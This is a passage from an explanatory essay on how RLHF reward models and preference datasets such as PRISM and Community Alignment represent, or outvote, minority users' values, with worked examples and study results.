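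In the most important experiment for the question of annotators, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another team's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although the training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

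A developer could therefore recruit annotators who matched the census perfectly and still get reward models with different values by starting from different language models. How far this effect extends is uncertain, because the tests used one-word answers and the models that the researchers trained themselves were small. Inherited values also explain the differences between reward models better than they explain the ranking of groups that Elle's models shared. Elle's seven models included ones built on DeBERTa and on Pythia, two unrelated language models, so a shared inheritance would have to come from general text that both had learned from.

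### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

A larger test of reward models also found that the underlying language model mattered. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 16 reward models and 11 policies that had learned directly from people's choices. One of their datasets pairs two continuations of the same sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

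Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, gave the higher score to the continuation that contradicted the stereotype in 49 per cent of pairs. This average is close to even because the model leaned against stereotypes about religion (60 per cent) and race (57 per cent) but towards those about occupation (42 per cent) and gender (36 per cent). The category figures are converted from the log-odds in the paper. Of the 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured continuations that contradicted them. On race, seven favoured stereotypes, seven favoured continuations that contradicted them, and two showed no clear preference.

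Developers often choose a reward model by its position on RewardBench, a standard test of how well such models pick the better answer. Across 24 models, those with higher scores were better at recognising safe and moral answers (a correlation of 0.80), but the score was almost unrelated to how strongly a model preferred male or female pronouns (−0.09). Higher-scoring models also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but this relationship disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models built on the same family of language models. They concluded that the family was the better predictor. Families also differ in age, size and preference data, so this comparison, unlike the experiments with Gemma and Llama, doesn't isolate the effect of general text.

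Small changes to the test can change how biased a model appears. InternLM2-7B favoured the continuation that contradicted the stereotype in 59 per cent of pairs, but the share fell to 45 per cent when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models the researchers studied closely. Elle's ranking of groups also calls for caution, since Elle checked the effect of different prompt formats on only one survey question.

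Avoiding stereotypes is also a different goal from reflecting people's preferences. A reward model could pass every test of this kind and still give low scores to the answers a devout or elderly user would like best. Still, the results show that a developer can't use an average score or leaderboard rank to find out which groups a reward model treats badly. Elle's models all did worse on stereotype questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, which a single accuracy figure would also have hidden.

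### How far chatbots are from national populations

Users interact with the policy, which the reward model only partly shapes. To compare policies with whole countries, researchers often use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their values. Political scientists plot the results on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. A map from the journal PNAS Nexus, reproduced in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*, places five of OpenAI's earlier models among 107 countries and territories. "Which Humans?", a study by a Harvard team, made a similar comparison. It found that language models align most closely with Western societies, according to MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026).

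The Economist repeated the exercise with 25 leading models in 2026. Almost all of them gave answers in the secular and socially progressive part of the map, some further in that direction than Sweden, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for chatbots' answers in English.

The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931. Its answers were much more conservative, though still less traditional than the prevailing values in some countries in Latin America and Africa. Talkie is only one model and differs from the others in more than its training text, but its answers support the idea that general text strongly influences a model's values. The specialists Mediafax cites also point to fine-tuning, when developers set rules for tone and sensitive subjects.

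The pattern is similar for American politics. In a Washington Post test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57 per cent of cases and gave only left-leaning answers in the other 43 per cent. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but still fewer than its exclusively left-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. According to The Decoder, Grok's developers probably used the same data as everyone else, or even other chatbots' outputs.

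These results are hard to reconcile with Elle's, since less educated Southerners are not an obvious match for left-leaning chatbots. The two sets of tests used different models from different years, and a chatbot's answers also reflect any rules its developer has added. Elle's method may also have picked out people mainly because their answers were evenly spread, not because of their opinions. Until someone tests a current chatbot together with its own reward model, neither set of results can be used to predict the other.

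How closely a chatbot's values match a population's also depends on the language people use with it. Han and Liu asked versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. A chatbot's answers might therefore match a bilingual user's values more closely in one language than in the other, a difference that records of the annotators' nationalities would not predict.

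### When an annotation is not a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an annotation often doesn't record something the annotator wants, although people who call for representative annotators assume that it does. They start from a survey finding that is more than 60 years old. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people had given to the same political questions at different times, and many of them looked almost random. People who have no opinion will often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant. Others make up their minds on the spot and are swayed by the wording. Annotators may also understand "helpful" differently. If one takes it to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while rating different things.

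In PRISM, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator had given identical content ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in another 14. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. PluriHarms, a second dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, gives a better idea. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. About 71 per cent differed by 15 points or less, so most people were fairly steady.

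Annotators' errors in PluriHarms did not cancel out. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That figure describes small panels of annotators, not the share of wrong labels in preference datasets generally. In a simulation with panels of five, described in the paper's appendix, keeping only the inconsistent annotators also flipped the verdicts for some prompts. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing any annotators leads to better reward models.

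Annotators' demographic traits, politics and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by matching the panel to the census or recruiting from particular groups. But inconsistency does more damage to the data on small groups. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 annotators belong to a minority and that 80 per cent of this minority prefer answer A. If all 20 express their real preference, the expected split is 16 to 4, and coin tosses would favour A by at least that much only 0.6 per cent of the time. If half of them have no preference and choose at random, the expected split is 13 to 7, which coin tosses would match or exceed 13 per cent of the time. The developer would then need roughly four times as many annotators from the minority to be as sure of its preference. So even if inconsistency weakens the case for exact proportions, it is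 a reason to recruit more people from small groups and ask them some questions twice.

Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier because of how Ghafouri and colleagues identified them. For each kind of harm, they divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance expected if the same person's ratings had been grouped at random. A low ratio means that someone rates all prompts about a topic such as privacy in much the same way. A high ratio may mean that they have no opinion about privacy, or that they distinguish carefully between privacy questions. Such distinctions could be why the "inconsistent" annotators seemed more permissive.

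Ruth would have the same problem rating pictures of cupboards. She would give plates stacked by size a high score if they were all dairy plates, and a low score if meat plates were mixed in. Her ratings would look erratic to a developer who had grouped the pictures by how the plates were stacked, and a filter for inconsistent annotators might remove her, the only person in the dataset who kept a kosher kitchen.

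## What one shared reward model does to a minority

Suppose the developer keeps Ruth in the dataset, the annotators match the population exactly, and all of them have real opinions and report them honestly. A reward model trained on their choices can still fail her, because it gives each answer a single score for everybody.

### Outvoted in a perfect sample

Ruth asks a chatbot what to cook for eight guests. Answer A is a beef lasagne with cheese sauce, and answer B is a vegetable lasagne. Of the annotators, 80 per cent choose A with probability 0.9. The other 20 per cent are vegetarians or people who, like Ruth, don't mix meat with dairy, and they choose B with probability 0.9. A's share of all the choices is

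0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces that share with a score gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, in A's favour. Separate models would have given the majority a gap of 2.20 in favour of A and the minority the same gap in favour of B. The pooled gap describes neither group, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it belongs to a "mythical user".

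A policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer suggests beef to everyone. RLHF normally limits how far the policy can move from the original language model, which makes the result less extreme. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the reward is not scaled up or down (a β of 1 in the RLHF formula given earlier), the new policy suggests beef 74 per cent of the time, to Ruth as to everyone else. Multiplying the reward by five raises that to 99.5 per cent.

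More data from the same population only makes the estimate of the gap more precise. With 100 comparisons, the gap could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.5. With 10,000, it is between 1.0 and 1.1. Recruiting extra people from the minority doesn't help much either. If they made up 40 per cent of the annotators, A would still get 58 per cent of the choices. B wins only if they outnumber the majority among the annotators, and then the model picks the wrong dinner for the majority.

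The household robot with a separate description of each type of user could still learn to recognise a rare type, but a single score cannot hold a second description. Ruth can get round this by mentioning her diet in her question, since a reward model scores the question and answer together. But she has to remember to do so each time, and Elle's tests give little reason to expect reward models to use such details well.

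### How strength of preference gets lost

Now suppose that the majority barely cares and chooses beef with probability 0.55, while the minority strongly prefers vegetable and chooses beef with probability 0.05. Beef's share of the choices is then 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the vegetable lasagne wins. That seems right, because the minority cares far more.

But the result depends on the majority hesitating. Someone who slightly prefers beef might still choose it every time. If all the annotators were that consistent, A would win with 80 per cent, although nobody's feelings had changed. A single choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so the strength of a preference counts only if it affects how consistently people choose. Inconsistency is a poor measure of that strength, because some of it comes from annotators who, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, have no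 real preference.

Even when hesitation reflects weak preference, the strength of a minority's preference has a limited effect on the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which 70 per cent of users prefer one option by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means they choose it 73 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent prefer the alternative by M points. If M is 3, the first option gets 52.6 per cent of all choices. If M is 10, it gets 51.2 per cent. The 70 per cent supply that much on their own, so the first option wins even if M is 100.

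Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the pairs, standard fitting weights each user's preferences by the variance of that user's choices. The variance is about 0.25 for someone who splits 55 to 45 on a pair and about 0.05 for someone who splits 95 to 5. They conclude that the most decided users are ignored in the limit. In their example, "capped" would be more accurate than "ignored", because removing these users, who make up 30 per cent of the total, would raise the first option's share from 51 to 73 per cent.

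Their alternative, the sign estimator, uses only which option in each pair got more votes, not the size of the majority. In simulations based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of cases. The proof that it works assumes that individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. A small group with very strong feelings breaks that symmetry, and in the 70–30 example the sign estimator would also pick the majority's option.

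Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of satisfaction is unavoidable for any method that gets one comparison from each person. They measure satisfaction from 0 to 1 and compare the average a method delivers with the best average possible. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time, then for some populations every such method delivers at most about 40 per cent of the best average. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than the best alternative they studied, especially when the policy has to stay close to the original language model. These are worst cases, and real populations may lose much less. It helps that people sometimes choose the answer they like less, because if they always chose the one they preferred, the worst case would get worse with every option added.

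### Hidden context and the Borda count

Real datasets contain many possible answers, so the outcome is harder to predict than a vote between two options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects people's choices. This missing information, which the paper calls hidden context, could be who the annotator is, what day it was, or which instructions the annotator received.

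They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and a flexible enough model, the scores rank the options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

BC(A) = (1/n) × the sum, over all n options X, of P(A preferred to X)

This is the average rate at which A wins, counting A as tied with itself. Suppose lentil soup joins the two lasagnes, and this time 60 per cent of people rank the dishes beef, vegetable, soup, while 40 per cent rank them vegetable, soup, beef. Beef beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, while the vegetable lasagne gets (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.63, because everyone prefers it to soup. The reward model therefore gives the vegetable lasagne the highest score. Without the soup, which nobody ranked first, beef would have won.

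The soup helps the minority here, but a different third dish could just as easily hurt it. The developer can therefore influence the winner by choosing which answers to show, even with the same annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that, under the Borda count, annotators can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. If the beef lovers claimed to prefer soup to vegetable lasagne, beef would win again.

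Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score information about the grant low, even though the other users lose far more from its absence than the majority gains. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of users would vote against it.

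If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.4, but the votes would be the same, so no algorithm could use them to tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context can't always reveal which option is best on average. They can when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but a grant that is crucial to some users and useless to others doesn't meet that condition. Giving extreme preferences more weight can also be unwise, since a small group might have dangerous ones.

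### Serving the worst-off group

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as an open question whether developers should pursue average satisfaction, the satisfaction of particular groups or individuals, or a compromise that works across groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues chose to maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group.

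They first proved that one reward model must leave a distinctive group with something worse than a policy made for it. The loss is at least

c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on the model and the training settings. The formula gives only a minimum, and size makes little difference to it. Shrinking a group from 20 per cent of the data to 1 per cent raises the minimum by less than a quarter.

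In their experiments, group size mattered much more. They had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different preferences and trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' annotations. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group. The last column averages the two figures, weighted by group size, as a test on typical users would.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
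|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1, the model was slightly less accurate than chance for the minority. At 10 to 1, it scored the answer they disliked higher 58 per cent of the time, yet a developer who looked only at the weighted average would think it as good as the model trained on equal groups.

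MaxMin-RLHF first trains several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the policy, it repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the policy's answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the policy to raise that score.

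Suppose the majority gives beef lasagne 2.2 points and vegetable lasagne 0, and the minority does the reverse. If those are the only two dishes, the policy should suggest each half the time, which gives both groups an average of 1.1. If there is also a mushroom pie that both groups score at 1.5, the policy should always suggest the pie. A policy that maximised the average would still choose beef, which averages 1.76 across the population.

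This requires comparing one group's scores with another's, so someone has to decide where each group's zero is, because the choices don't determine it. Predicted choices depend only on the differences between a group's scores, so adding 10 points to all the minority's scores would not change them. But it would make the majority look worse off, and the policy would go back to suggesting beef.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. The majority, 80 per cent, cared only that reviews were positive, while the minority cared only that they were short. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Neither group had to give anything up, so this was an easier problem than one where the groups' preferences conflict.

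The researchers then used a larger language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. For one pair of groups, a policy trained with a single reward model on data split 10 to 1 between majority and minority won 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5 and 60 per cent. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group. Under that condition, the single reward model's figures were 56 and 52 per cent, so a fairer estimate of the second group's gain is 8 points rather than 15, and the test used only 50 prompts.

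### When the worst-off group is small

A real minority would usually supply less than half the data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities that supplied between 1 and 20 per cent. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF worked for it, and only minorities with a share of roughly 20 per cent came close to parity with the majority.

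MaxMin-RLHF can serve a small minority badly because it trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons. If a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and the minority made 1 per cent of them, the minority's reward model has 100 to learn from. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about ten times larger than it would be with all 10,000. MaxMin-RLHF then optimizes heavily for the minority using a badly inaccurate estimate of its preferences.

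Mukherjee and colleagues therefore split the reward model into a shared part and a part for each group:

score for group u = w(u,1) × f(1) + w(u,2) × f(2) + ...

All groups share the features f, which might correspond to traits such as correctness or brevity, and the model learns them from the whole dataset. Only the weights w differ between groups, so a minority's few comparisons have to determine just a handful of weights instead of an entire reward model. However, the features may miss something a small group cares about if the majority's choices barely reveal it. The weights also can't be negative, so groups that want opposite things need separate features.

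The researchers tested this on film reviews and answers to school maths problems. For the main film-review results, they changed the groups so that the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mostly positive but also short. In the maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief answers and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average satisfaction. A policy given the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

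| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15 per cent, presumably because the minority then had enough data for its own reward model. Oddly, MaxMin-RLHF did worse on maths with a 5 per cent minority than with a 1 per cent one. Training may vary more from run to run than the paper's small error margins suggest.

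The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 20 per cent in win rate, comes from the 5 per cent row for maths. In that row, SharedRep-RLHF's answers won 25 per cent of the time against those of the policy that had access to the true preferences, compared with 5 per cent for MaxMin-RLHF. So even with SharedRep-RLHF, the minority would have been better off with the other policy's answer about three times out of four. The method also needs the two groups to have something in common, which the researchers built into both tasks.

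They also assumed that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, or can find out by clustering. A clustering algorithm would be unlikely to find annotators like Ruth if there were only a few of them, each answering a few questions about food.

### Gaps between real groups

The groups in those experiments were artificial. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models with the choices of real people in PRISM, which has about 1,500 participants. It turned each participant's ratings into pairs of answers and measured how often each reward model preferred the answer the participant had rated higher. Depending on the model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 4 to 8 for ethnicity, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender.

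Religion may have come first partly because it has more categories, including very small ones. Even if a model treats everyone alike, the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger among ten groups than among three, and the figures for small groups vary more by chance. One model's 10-point gap between religions was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test, but most of the other models' gaps were.

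*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of language models acting as judges, found a related problem. Some groups had several annotators per item and others only one, and a single answer is harder to match than a spread of answers. When each group had one annotation per item, the gaps between groups became much smaller in models without instruction training, and a few reversed. The gaps also shrank in instruction-trained models, but the racial gaps kept the same direction. The size of a reported gap may therefore depend as much on the dataset as on the model.

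Another benchmark, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), reports that for every reward model it tested, average scores differed significantly between the two groups in at least 23 of the 28 pairs. This is weaker evidence of unfairness, because a model can give one group's texts lower scores on average and still rank the answers within each group correctly.

Li and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps by having a language model answer controversial questions from different groups' perspectives, then retraining the reward model to score those answers more equally. For a small model based on Llama, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but scores on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning dropped by 5 to 11 points. Agreement rose for some poorly served groups but could fall for well-served ones, so part of the narrowing may have come from serving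 the majority worse. Equal scores also don't help Ruth much if she strongly prefers one answer.

### Training on disagreement

According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), standard reward models don't record disagreement, and predict similar scores whether annotators were split or unanimous. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed capturing disagreement by learning a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of their method, the text of the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent with harmlessness alone, and only 53 per cent with both, a sign that the combined scores also depended on something missing from the text.

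They also had the model rate each answer by the bottom of its range of possible scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, while the cautious model did so 13 per cent of the time. The cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower. Such caution would steer the chatbot away from answers that a minority hates, but perhaps also from answers that only a minority needs.

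In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used disagreement to set how far apart a reward model should score two answers. They asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and calculated a margin from the split, which is 1 if all ten judgements agree and 0 if they divide five to five. During training, a larger margin requires a larger gap between the preferred answer's score and the other's. They asked three people to estimate how ten others would vote on 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, but hardly changed on questions with one right answer.

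Both sides of that comparison are guesses about the public, one by a language model and the other by three people. The method also still favours the majority's preference. If the ten judgements on Ruth's lasagne split eight to two, the margin is 0.6 instead of 1, so the gap between the reward model's scores should be smaller, but the beef will still score higher.

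## Datasets built to include more people

Developers need to know who made each choice in a preference dataset if they want separate scores for different groups or a policy that works well for the worst-off group. Few datasets record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does, linking each rating from 1,500 people born in 75 countries to a profile of the person who gave it. Much later research builds on PRISM, including a 2026 study that returned to the same participants.

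### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research studies. For the UK and the US, Prolific offers samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers planned for 300 people in each country but ended up with 341 in the UK and 386 in the US, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who came back after others had taken their places. They also ran 31 smaller studies elsewhere, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar share.

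PRISM's quotas could only divide places among people who had signed up to Prolific, and every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa. The dataset covers 75 countries of birth, but not in proportion to their populations. It includes nine people born in India and four born in China, and 23 countries have a single participant each. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it includes only English speakers and skews White, Western and educated. About 65 per cent of participants were White, 59 per cent had a degree, and 42 per cent were born in the US or the UK. PRISM is still far broader than earlier datasets. It has 106 people aged 65 or over, while none of the 28 people who did most of the work on Anthropic's early data was older than 54.

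Participants first described their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the model that had scored highest. This produced 8,011 conversations. Unlike a choice between two answers, a slider can record that someone found one answer slightly disappointing and another dreadful. But people use sliders differently, so two people who like an answer equally may score it 70 and 50.

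Participants asked their own questions, so changing who takes part also changes what the data are about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Most topics still drew a mix of people; for example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same thing also rated answers differently, so the disagreements in PRISM don't come only from differences in topic.

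### Letting different samples choose the model

Kirk and colleagues would ideally have trained a separate model on each group's ratings to find out whether the choice of raters affects users. Instead they ran a simulation that needed fewer resources, in which different groups chose among the 21 existing models. They drew a sample of American participants, found the model this sample rated highest on average, and calculated how satisfied other people would be if they had to use it.

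The researchers repeated this many times with seven kinds of sample. Four contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole US sample, and the others contained 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each draw, they calculated how satisfied all the American participants were, and then how satisfied those who were not men, those who were not white, and those under 45 were. They measured satisfaction by average rating and, separately, by how often people had preferred the chosen model when they were shown its answer.

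Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that satisfied people less. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose people rate model X 2 points higher than model Y on average, but the difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 points. A sample of 10 people would then prefer model Y 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a sample of 100 and 2 per cent for a sample of 1,000.

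Drawing the sample from one group tended to make people outside that group worse off. Models chosen by samples of 100 men were also worse for the American participants as a whole than those chosen by mixed samples of 100. Models chosen by samples of white people, however, appeared to satisfy the whole population better than those chosen by mixed samples, while leaving non-white participants worse off.

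This can happen when the majority largely agrees. Suppose white people make up 70 per cent of a population and prefer model X by 3 points on average, while everyone else prefers model Y by 3 points. The population as a whole then prefers X by an average of 1.2 points. With the same spread as before, a sample of 100 white people would choose X 84 per cent of the time, but a sample of 100 people from the whole population would choose it only 66 per cent of the time. Leaving out the minority would therefore look like an improvement if judged by average satisfaction. A much larger mixed sample would also choose X almost every time, because the majority can still outvote everyone else when the data are proportional.

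*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a more extreme example of what an average can hide. One group chooses option A 80 per cent of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20 per cent of the time, but a model predicts 20 per cent for the first and 80 for the second. Its prediction for the whole population, 50 per cent, is correct, although it is wrong by 60 points about each group. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that estimates for finer groups may rest on far fewer respondents. PRISM has 42 Jewish participants, and its survey did not ask which of them keep kosher. If half of the 42 preferred a certain answer, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

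No single model satisfied most people in the simulation. Among American participants, even the most popular model's answers won only 45 per cent of the time against other models' answers. The results for the UK were similar.

The simulation doesn't show why the groups' choices differed. Men and women may have wanted different answers, or they may have asked about different subjects and favoured the models that handled those subjects well. The people who chose the models and the people who had to use them came from the same few hundred Americans, too few to represent the country on traits the researchers did not match. If none of the 21 models suited a minority, no choice of sample could have helped that group.

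### Answers that are too alike

The same problem arises within a dataset when annotators choose among answers that hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four answers rarely include one that leans traditional. They give the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular reminder that healing takes time.

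Suppose the developer's language model writes a religious reply 4 per cent of the time. A set of four independent replies will then include at least one religious reply about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴), which matches the average that Zhang and colleagues measured for traditional answers. In the other 85 per cent of sets, a religious annotator has no religious reply to choose, so recruiting a thousand more believers would mostly add more choices among secular replies.

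Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters using the opening prompts from PRISM. They had a language model simulate an annotator who always preferred the answer closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and trained chatbots on its choices. They then checked how often a trained chatbot's answers reflected that value better than the original chatbot's. When the annotator chose between PRISM's original answers, the trained chatbots barely beat chance, even though those answers came from 21 different models.

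To fix this, the researchers had one model write four answers together and told it to represent diverse values. On everyday prompts, the share of sets of four with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one that emphasised economic and physical security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Chatbots fine-tuned on choices among the more varied answers to PRISM's prompts beat the original chatbot roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

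The same language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, and it agreed with human labels only 78 to 86 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn these values in training when the options differ, but not how well it would learn them from real annotators. Also, 40 per cent of the sets still had no traditional answer, and a language model decided what counted as diverse. If Ruth asked how to arrange her kitchen, it might suggest sorting plates by size, colour, frequency of use or family custom, but never mention keeping meat and dairy plates apart.

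Zhang and colleagues used the remedy to collect a dataset, Community Alignment, from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares it with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries of residence | 38 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |

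The other languages are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so researchers have to look for similar questions. Annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices in words. Someone like Ruth could write that she chose a menu because it kept meat and dairy apart, a reason that researchers would otherwise need many comparisons to infer.

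These annotators came from a data-labelling platform, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. They are separate from the 15,000 people in the same researchers' nationally representative survey. The dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity across the five countries, but Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative because, unlike the survey, it is not matched on education or region. Community Alignment covers more languages and a wider range of answers than PRISM, but far fewer countries, and none in Africa.

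### Drawing a panel by lot

Recruiting new annotators is expensive, so *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses sortition to try to make PRISM's existing pool resemble the American public. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use this method to choose members by lot while meeting quotas.

The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A category that included 20 per cent of American adults had to make up between 18 and 22 per cent of the panel. An algorithm then searched for panels of 145 people that met all the quotas, and set up a lottery to choose one of those panels. The lottery makes the lowest chance of selection for any person as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Sana and colleagues trained one model, Hard Panel, only on the choices of a single panel drawn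 this way. They trained another, Soft Panel, on everyone's choices, weighted by each person's chance of selection.

Suppose a pool of annotators has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of 10 must include 4 graduates and 6 non-graduates. Each graduate has a 5 per cent chance of a seat (4/80) and each non-graduate has a 30 per cent chance (6/20). Weighting each person by that chance gives the graduates a total weight of 4 and the non-graduates a total of 6, the intended ratio. The correction reduces precision, because each non-graduate's opinions, including any mistakes, now count six times as much as a graduate's. The 100 weighted annotators provide about as much information as 50 with equal weights.

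If the pool had no non-graduates, weighting could not help, because there would be no choices to multiply, and no panel could meet the quota. The developer would have to recruit some non-graduates or drop the quota, which would leave only the graduates' preferences. A group with only a few members in the pool can also limit the size of the whole panel. If a group makes up a quarter of the population but has only 30 members in the pool, a panel that matches the population exactly cannot exceed 120 people. The largest panel that could meet the American quotas from PRISM's 1,394 usable annotators had 145 people.

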